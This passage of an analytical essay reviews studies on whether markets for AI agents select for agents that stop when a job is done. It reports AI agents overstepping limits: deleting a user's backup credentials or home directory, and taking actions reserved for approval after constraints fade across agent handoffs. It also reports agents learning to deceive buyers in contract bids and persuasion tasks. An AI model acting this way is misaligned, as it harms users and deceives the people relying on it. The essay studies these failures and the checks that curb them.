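Pilgrim and colleagues designed their market to demonstrate correlated traits. Each run had 20 agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. For 25 rounds, the agents answered arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

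An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude write a variation of its prompt, and replaced the bankrupt agent with a new one that used this prompt. No agent knew the payment rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could plan around the rules.

One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Another ignored mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote, so agents broke even at 100 tokens per answer. A neutral version used no money and removed two randomly chosen agents each round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

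| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The charge for tokens nearly halved how much the agents wrote, and the surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The charge also greatly reduced the agents' accuracy, which this market did not reward. Claude does this arithmetic much better when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral version, so selection didn't create it.

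The changes in the neutral version were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting a prompt may by itself make agents work more carefully. If so, the charge for tokens reduced accuracy despite this tendency. The same tendency may explain part of the improvement under fines, where final accuracy was 94%, compared with 67% in the neutral version. That difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference in token use was not.

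The agents stopped sooner when they were charged for effort, but they stopped before they had done the task well enough. A bounded agent stops once it has done the task well enough, so this result doesn't show that charging for effort favours bounded agents. A bookkeeping agent could likewise use less computing time by leaving half the payments unmatched.

The experiment was also limited to one model and one kind of task, and it used a payment rule instead of AI buyers. That rule paid for wrong answers, which few customers would do for long. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where someone checks the work. They didn't test a market that prices accuracy and tokens together, although a purchasing agent that scores both price and on-time jobs would create something closer to that.

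### What came with sales, votes and contracts

Researchers could have predicted the loss of accuracy, because they already knew how much written reasoning helps with arithmetic. Experiments on persuasion have produced less obvious side effects, mainly dishonesty.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In some runs, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They told the models to stay truthful.

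Training with the comments made Qwen's social media posts more popular. They beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. With the same method, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

El and Zou looked for five kinds of harmful content in the work of two models, and nine of the ten rates rose after selection for approval. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even as the posts became more popular. Disinformation rose in the other model's posts under the same kind of selection. If boundedness also varies by model in this way, there may be no general answer to whether better performance comes with open-endedness.

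One result suggests selection was not the only cause. When El and Zou trained Qwen on the preferred sales pitches alone, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, yet the new pitches were hardly more popular than the old. Training a model on pitches picked at random would show how much these rates rise without selection, much as the neutral version did for the arithmetic agents.

People also chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests that human buyers can reward some of the same writing that simulated buyers do, though it doesn't show that people preferred the false claims.

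In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, and an AI buyer, GPT-4o, chose between them. GPT-4o read what the agents said but couldn't see their true abilities, costs or timelines. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions to do better.

When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after this single revision and Qwen3-Max's rose from 8% to 44%, though neither agent was any better at the work it was bidding for. The share of turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 52% to 68% for Qwen3-Max.

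But the six models had already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of their first sessions, before the revision, which then made them somewhat more dishonest. They may also have learned to present themselves better without lying. When Ying and colleagues steered agents towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid, and about 40% of its turns were deceptive, compared with 82% when it revised its instructions freely. It still made more than five false claims per session.

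These agents learned rather than evolved, because each one revised itself and nobody copied the winners. As in *Toolflation*, the client could not check claims, and the bidders had no reputation to lose. Deception may be less closely linked to success where agents can lose future work by lying.

The two experiments did not measure boundedness. An agent could lie to win a bookkeeping contract and still be bounded, if it did the books and then stopped. The experiments do show that a reward for being chosen can change traits that the chooser never meant to reward.

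### Planning and success in a simulated job market

Long-range planning seems closer to open-endedness than dishonesty does. *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) studied whether such planning helps agents win work. In its simulated freelance market, agents repeatedly chose between bidding for jobs and training to improve a skill. A formula assigned the jobs by weighing each agent's price against its reputation.

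Agents whose written reasoning showed more planning earned more, with a correlation of 0.70. Telling agents to plan added little or nothing to their earnings, though, while telling them to assess their own strengths and weaknesses helped much more. Chiu and colleagues suspect the instruction to plan had little effect because the agents already planned without it. The correlation may not support the forecast, because stronger models may both plan more and earn more without the planning causing the higher earnings.

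Even if planning does give agents an advantage, an agent that plans can still have a limited goal. A bookkeeping agent may need to plan for a year of tax deadlines and then have nothing left to do. Every agent in this market aimed to earn as much as possible, so the simulation provided no comparison between bounded agents and open-ended ones.

It did show how selection on price can reduce agents' skill, which buyers value. When agents could see the winning bids, they undercut one another and trained less. Very price-sensitive clients got less skilled agents on average. Agents trained more when their pay depended on the quality of their work than when they were paid a flat fee.

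A later version of the study, *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, reports that a small number of agents tended to win most of the work, partly because one agent can do many jobs at once. With so few winners, chance has more influence on how bounded the agents in use are. If two bookkeeping agents win most of the contracts, their limits become the norm, even if boundedness and performance are unrelated across all the agents on sale. Similarly, in eight of the ten runs of Pilgrim and colleagues' market that charged for tokens, every agent at the end descended from one original agent, so its other habits could have spread along with its brevity.

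### When persistence pays

The strongest argument for a negative link is that an agent with more to gain keeps trying after others give up. If it therefore finishes more jobs, a purchasing agent that rewards finished jobs will favour it. Nobody has measured this for open-ended goals, but researchers have measured whether agents that put in more effort do better.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 real software problems four times each. Models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, which fits the case for persistence. But GPT-5 did well at low cost, and Kimi-K2 had the lowest accuracy despite using the most tokens.

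Models differ in ability as well as persistence, so it is more useful to compare one model's four attempts at the same problem. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the next cheapest and then levelled off, so a little more effort seems to help, but only up to a point. In the expensive attempts, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Even this comparison can mislead, because an attempt that goes wrong early becomes expensive as the agent tries to rescue it, and stopping sooner would have saved money without making the attempt succeed.

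Agents also use many tokens on problems they can't solve. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think the models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), summarising research on token use, notes that agents use some of the extra tokens after they already have a passing solution. This comes closest to a failure of boundedness, because the agent has already done the task.

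Whether a buyer favours the persistent agent depends on how the buyer compares agents. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 jobs and finish 70, spending $1 on computing for each of those 70. On each of the other 30, one agent gives up after spending $1 and the other after spending $3. The agent that gives up sooner costs $1.43 per finished job, and the persistent one costs $2.29. Even if the persistent agent finished all 100 jobs for the same total, it would cost $1.60 per finished job, so a buyer that looks only at this figure will never choose it.

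But suppose each finished job is worth $38 to the owner. The persistent agent costs $60 more in total, so it is the better choice if it finishes at least two of the 30 jobs that the other agent abandoned. When computing is cheap compared with the value of the work, a sensible buyer will accept a lot of wasted effort.

Developers can't always make agents cheaper by having them do less, either. In one experiment described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, cutting 38% of the text that tools returned to an agent raised its bill by almost 7%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing.

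### Whether agents that overstep get more done

Training on long tasks is another reason to expect a negative link. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) relay a suggestion from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, that such training made the model too proactive. It sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it runs into a small problem or an unclear request. If the explanation is right, the training that lets an agent finish long jobs also makes it more likely to exceed its instructions. Buyers who favor agents that can finish long jobs would then also get more overreach.

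This is speculation about one model. In their own tests of three recent models, Lim and Neo found overreach was low on average and similar across the three. If agents differ little in this trait, the covariance can't be large, so selection for performance would change the trait slowly in either direction.

Other measurements suggest that restraint and performance can go together. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 500 harmless tasks that offered opportunities to do more than the user had asked. In one task, the user asked for a folder to be tidied, and three of the four products tested also deleted a backup file holding the only copy of some login details. The table shows how often each product went out of scope, averaged over three models that all four could run, and how often it completed the task.

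| Product | Went out of scope | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17.4% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 11.2% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 8.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.9% | 74.8% |

Among the four agents, the less an agent overstepped, the more tasks it completed. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped least and completed the most. If this pattern held for agents in general, buyers who rewarded completion would unknowingly favour restraint too.

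Four products are too few to establish a pattern, and the completion rates are only five percentage points apart. Qu and colleagues also excluded OpenHands runs that timed out. If more than about 7% of its runs timed out, counting them as failures would move OpenHands from first place to last. Asking also takes up the user's time, which the completion rate doesn't measure.

Overreach depends heavily on the software around the model, and this may be the more important finding for selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands. Developers can apparently change an agent's restraint a great deal while keeping the model that provides most of its ability. This makes a permanent trade-off between restraint and ability less likely, but developers could remove restraint just as easily.

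According to *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of overreach, standard tests of task completion count a run as a success even if the agent also exceeded its authority. The agent that deleted the login details would pass if it had tidied the folder. An AI buyer that relied on such scores would give no direct weight to restraint, so its choices could affect restraint only through correlated traits.

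### How the link may depend on the job

These measurements don't support the claim that better performance consistently goes with more boundedness, or with less. The link probably depends on whether a job has a clear end. A buyer that scores agents on price and completed bookkeeping should tend to favour one that stops when the books are done. A buyer that ranks agents by total savings would tend to favour one that never stops looking for more savings, at least while computing is cheap.

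The evidence on stopping may be too encouraging, because it comes mostly from coding, where tests can show that a solution works. Many jobs that firms give to agents, such as finding customers or improving a website, have no such test.

Effort and overreach are also imperfect measures of boundedness. An agent can use millions of tokens on a large job with a fixed end, or use few tokens on each small job while pursuing a goal that never ends. To measure directly how boundedness relates to performance, researchers would need a stopping test, like the one a certifier could use, that checks whether an agent's computing use levels off as its allowance grows. With about 200 agents that varied in both stopping and performance, they would usually detect a correlation between the two as small as 0.2. They would have to test jobs with and without a clear end separately, because opposite correlations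 could cancel out if the results were combined.

Researchers could then test the effect of selection by repeating Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment with bookkeeping instead of arithmetic. An AI buyer would choose agents by price and completed work, and the researchers would give the stopping test to agents from the first and last rounds. They would again need a neutral version without selection, because a model that rewrites prompts might add or delete stopping rules anyway.

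## Whether human limits survive delegation to an AI buyer

Even if the best-performing agents tend to be less bounded, people's preference for limits could keep agents bounded if it has enough influence on purchases. The forecast's third premise is that this influence weakens when an AI agent does the buying. For a preference for limits to affect which bookkeeping agent the firm hires, the owner must hold it and state it in the brief. The purchasing agent must then understand it, weigh it against price and punctuality, and pass it on to any other agent that helps with the choice.

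Nobody seems to have traced a person's preference for boundedness through to a purchase by an AI buyer. The existing evidence covers separate parts of that process, and most of it concerns permissions or ordinary products.

### Whether people set limits when they can

The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%.

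Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They apparently still supervised it, but had switched from approving every action to stepping in when something looked wrong. This works when a programmer is watching the code change, but it would work less well with a purchasing agent that compares candidates and signs a contract within a minute.

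Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, perhaps because long tasks have too many steps to approve one by one. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could see only part of each customer's system.

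Some of the restraint came from the model. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, and 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. So users may get some limits they never asked for.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. Most of those requests probably deserve approval. People reject far more of the plans that Claude Code presents, 39%, though perhaps because the plans are poor rather than because they go too far. Even so, the difference suggests that people exercise more judgement over an occasional decision about the direction of the work than over a stream of small ones. A purchasing agent might learn more about its owner's limits by asking once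 what a bookkeeping agent may do than by requesting approval for every purchase.

Developers also choose limits for users who keep an agent's default settings. In August, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans. Under this setting, a separate AI check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment, and lets the rest proceed.

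There seem to be no comparable public figures on how many people set spending caps for their agents. Caps and approvals limit an agent's actions rather than its goals, so people's use of them is only indirect evidence that they want agents with limited goals.

### How much one stated detail can do

An AI buyer can respond strongly to a preference that its principal states. *Welcome to the B2A Economy* (Moore and Moore, 2026) tested four personal agents (Muse, Instinct, Grok Bot and Dots) on 1,270 requests for products and software, with 11,307 completed runs. Moore and Moore work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and their partner in the tests sells services that make businesses more visible to AI agents. Both parties therefore benefit if businesses think they can influence what agents choose.

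When a request was broad, the agents chose mainly on price and reviews. They picked a cheaper Shark hairdryer over a Dyson in 91% of runs. But they picked the Dyson in 51% of runs when the user mentioned fine or colour-treated hair, and in 88% when the user mentioned needing a hairdryer every day. Similarly, they never chose Adobe for general graphic design, but always chose it when the user needed professional-level output.

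This is somewhat encouraging for an owner who cares about limits. A single detail such as "Our last agent cancelled an insurance policy by mistake" might likewise turn a purchasing agent away from the $38 bookkeeping agent. But the agents considering the Dyson could connect daily use to facts about it, such as its weight and noise. If bookkeeping agents' listings don't mention limits, the purchasing agent can't connect the owner's remark to anything in them.

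The preference also has no effect on products the agent never considers. Muse usually began with at most 50 options from Meta's own catalogue, and when it also browsed the web, it read three product pages on average. A bookkeeping agent with excellent limits could be missing from both the initial options and those pages.

Personal agents may know more about a user than the current request contains. Moore and Moore report that these agents first check what they have stored about the user, so an owner who once complained about an intrusive agent might not have to mention it again. Stored preferences can also cause trouble when an agent applies them too widely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies 695 incidents between people and agents, attributes 56 to behaviour that drifted from what the user currently wanted. In another 44, agents extended authority given for one purpose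 to other activities.

### What models assume when the brief leaves something out

When the brief doesn't mention limits, a purchasing agent chooses according to its model's default preferences, which can differ considerably from people's.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between hotel rooms for a user. Each room had a price, a view, a floor and several extras. They worked out from 240 choices how much more a model would pay for each feature, and compared these amounts with those from an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. The table gives the results in Hong Kong dollars when the model had no information about the user.

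| Feature | Hotel guests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |

All three models undervalued the view and overvalued the club, partly because the club's description was longer and mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues removed those details, the amount Llama would pay for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A developer might similarly get purchasing agents to give a limit more weight by describing it at greater length, though its rivals could also describe their savings at greater length.

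The models also paid more than the guests did for a cancellable booking. This is mildly encouraging because a refundable booking, like a limit on an agent, protects the user if something goes wrong.

Information about the user could override these defaults. When the researchers described the user as a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, and the other two models did so over 95% of the time. Real students sometimes pay a little more for a refundable room. When the user was a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's choices implied that it would pay more than HK$92,000 for access to the club.

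An owner who accurately writes "we're on a tight budget" could therefore unintentionally cause a purchasing agent to ignore limits altogether, even if the agent would have given them some weight by default. Examples of past choices may convey the balance between budget and limits better, but not reliably. Adding three cheap choices to the student's description made Llama's valuations more realistic, while GPT-4o's remained very low.

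Defaults also include an attitude to risk, which matters when an agent may occasionally make a $2,000 mistake. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. They described each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. They found that a simple formula fitted the choices fairly well:

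value = expected return − *β* × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

A higher *β* means greater risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive *β*, but it ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 10% and 30%. With these percentages treated as plain numbers, Qwen3-8B, with a *β* of 0.0031, values the safer portfolio at 5.2 and the riskier one at 6.9. Ministral-3-8B, with a *β* of 0.0114, values them at 3.0 and −1.4. The two models would usually make opposite choices for an owner who hadn't mentioned risk.

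A default aversion to risk could help bounded agents, since an agent that asks before going beyond its assigned work should make fewer serious mistakes. But these models were given exact risk figures, which a purchasing agent would rarely have. They also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and might choose differently if they could reason. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also affected how strongly they preferred one of the original two, which could change their choice when the two were close.

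Training can change such a default. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards two levels of risk aversion, and its choices between new portfolios matched both targets closely. A developer could perhaps use the same method to train a purchasing agent to value limits. The company selling the agent would usually choose the target, and the owner might never learn what it was.

Defaults may also make AI buyers more alike than their owners are. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game where players chose which potions to learn to brew. People explored gradually and in different ways. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model differed little. In Moore and Moore's tests, a product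 chosen by one personal agent had a 73% chance of also being chosen by at least one other. This similarity makes shared blind spots more likely when briefs leave out limits.

### Skill at writing instructions

Detailed instructions can have the opposite effect and make agents differ as much as people do. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over the $4,000 difference. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and could test them as often as they liked. A better deal earned a bigger bonus, so they all had the same goal.

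When AI agents negotiated for people, the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. Individual characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents knew nothing about the people they represented. The text of the instructions explained 63%. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's objective "machine fluency", and find that some kinds of people have more of it than others.

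These people knew exactly what they wanted and had a payment to remind them. An owner who wants a bookkeeping agent with sensible limits has a vaguer aim, and may not find out for years whether the brief conveyed that aim. Firms whose owners write good briefs would then choose agents with such limits, while other firms would choose whatever their purchasing agents favour by default.

Exact figures are probably easier to convey to an agent than general wishes. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic's employees got more when they named higher prices, but not when they asked for tougher bargaining. One person's agent identified their taste correctly but missed that they didn't need a second snowboard, and it bought one identical to the one they already owned.

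### Choices the owner never sees

An owner can write a perfect brief and still not know how the agent carries it out. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses an agent that chooses which model and how many tokens to use, while the principal sees only the quality of the work. The agent pays for the computing but receives only a share of the work's value, so it may choose a cheap model even when a better one would be worth the cost.

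For example, suppose an agent can do a job with a cheap model for $2 or a better one for $10, and the results are worth $40 and $80 to the owner. If the agent receives 15% of the value and pays for the model itself, it makes $4 with the cheap model and $2 with the better one, so it uses the cheap one. At 25%, it makes $8 and $10, so it uses the better one. The owner should pay more than 20%, the point at which the agent switches, because keeping 75% of $80 leaves $60, while the cheap model can never leave the owner more than $38.

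Sreenivas and Larson's full model also lets the agent choose its effort, with each extra token improving the work less than the last. They tested the theory on mathematics problems, using two small Llama models as the cheap option and the better one. The theory predicted that the agent would switch when its share reached about 37%. A learning algorithm that started without this knowledge switched at about 41%.

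Paying for results works here because the principal can measure quality at no cost, whereas owners seldom see overreach. A larger share of the value would encourage the agent to use a model that produces better books, but would not discourage it from using one that oversteps more often.

The hidden choice of model can considerably affect whether limits hold. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents office tasks in which the user had reserved certain actions for their own approval. A team made up only of one strong model took reserved actions in 0.6% of tasks, compared with 12.5% when weaker models did the work under a strong lead agent. An owner who bought the second team because of its lead agent's reputation would get much less restraint than expected.

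### What a chain of agents passes on

An owner's preference may also have to pass through several agents. Suppose the owner's brief conveys 80% of the weight the owner places on limits. The purchasing agent passes on 80% of the weight in the brief to a second agent, which makes the final choice. If the second agent applies 80% of what it receives, limits get 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the weight the owner places on them.

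In the earlier example of correlated traits, a weight of 0.2 on boundedness was enough to keep boundedness from falling. For a weight of 0.2 to remain at the end of this chain, the owner must start with 0.2 ÷ 0.512, or about 0.39. The table shows the starting weight needed for other chains.

| Share each link passes on | One link | Three links | Five links | Ten links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.86 |
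| 90% | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 97% | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

A modest loss at each link hardly matters in a short chain. But if the loss is large, owners would soon have to care implausibly much about limits on bookkeeping agents, and their derived demand would be too weak to keep those agents bounded.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a principal's intent in general. If each agent loses 3% of that intent, a chain of five loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. The paper notes that companies have the same difficulty when managers delegate to other managers, and that in a chain of agents the monitor is often another agent. As a remedy, it proposes giving each agent no more authority than the agent before it had.

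These calculations assume that loss is gradual. Limits on what an agent may do seem to fail more abruptly, because an agent can remember a rule but stop treating it as binding. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift", in which a safety limit loses its practical force as agents delegate and communicate.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. One agent correctly noticed that an action, such as sending a document outside the company, needed approval. A second agent wrote a summary or plan, and a third acted on it. In one example, the second agent still mentioned the missing approval in its summary but called it a formality that shouldn't delay the work, and the third agent tried to send the document.

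When the researchers simulated several rounds of compression, 97% of the resulting handoffs weakened the limit, and the last agent chose the forbidden action in 32% of cases. Of the handoffs that left the problem for someone else to resolve, only 77% weakened the limit, but 61% led to the forbidden action. The researchers designed these handoffs to put pressure on limits and told the last agent not to stop for mere caveats, so the results show how limits can fail but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

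Xu and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use, where agents had no reason to break a limit except to finish the job. Supervising agents divided the work and other agents carried it out. Teams with one level of supervision took a reserved action in 2.7% of tasks, and teams with three levels did so in 19.8%. A single agent with the same tasks and tools never did so in more than 1% of tasks. Deeper teams also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth alone may not explain the increase.

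They also describe a real case from July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and an agent working under Codex deleted most of the user's home directory.

Networks of equals took reserved actions in fewer than 1% of tasks, but completed 86% of tasks, compared with 97% for the supervised teams. A purchasing agent that ranks teams by completed work would choose the supervised teams without detecting that they take reserved actions more often.

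### Limits that need not fade

Agents can pass on a limit without summarising it. When Sun and colleagues passed the original limit on directly, every handoff preserved it and no agent chose a forbidden action. They could also repair damaged handoffs by restoring the full description. In one set, this raised how often the last agent recognised the limit from 6% to 99% and cut how often it chose the forbidden action from 85% to zero.

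The label with the instruction to stop mattered most. In a separate test, adding only that label reduced forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding only the missing requirement reduced them to 73%. Owners might therefore do better to write "do not hire an agent that acts outside its assigned work without asking" in the brief than to explain why asking is desirable.

Software can also compare each action with the user's original request instead of relying on what other agents pass on. Xu and colleagues found that this check reduced unauthorised actions with every combination of models they tested, and lowered the share of completed tasks by only 1.6 percentage points overall. They also tested the remedy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, in which each agent can pass on only the same permissions or narrower ones. It blocked so much necessary work that task completion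 fell by up to 36 percentage points. Narrowing permissions at each step is sound in principle, but an agent that narrows them too far leaves the next one unable to do its job.

For purchases, the equivalent would be checking the final choice against the owner's own words. A payment mandate already does this for price and seller.

An AI check may also apply a limit more consistently than a hurried person. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check stayed equally strict.

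Anthropic sells this product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own projects. Still, the result supports the earlier hope that a purchasing agent would check fifty candidates more consistently than its owner.

The comparison is less favourable when a limit needs interpretation. A dangerous command is visible before it runs, but a listing may not show that a bookkeeping agent will overstep once it starts work. The automatic check also enforces categories of harm that Anthropic wrote, whereas someone must write an owner's rule clearly, and there must be a way to tell which agents satisfy it, such as a certificate.

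A strict rule can also cause problems. It would reject an excellent agent that narrowly failed the test, and it might reject every candidate. The purchasing agent would then have to go back to the owner, who might drop the rule to get the books done.

If such rules work, only some owners need to use them. Suppose half the available bookkeeping agents are bounded, and purchasing agents without a rule choose the two kinds equally often. If a fifth of purchases carry a strict rule to hire only bounded agents, bounded agents get all of that fifth and half of the rest, or 60% in total. That is 20% more sales than they would otherwise get, which in this market equals the required weight of 0.2. But if only 51% of the rules survive until the final choice, owners would have to attach the rule to about 39% of purchases.
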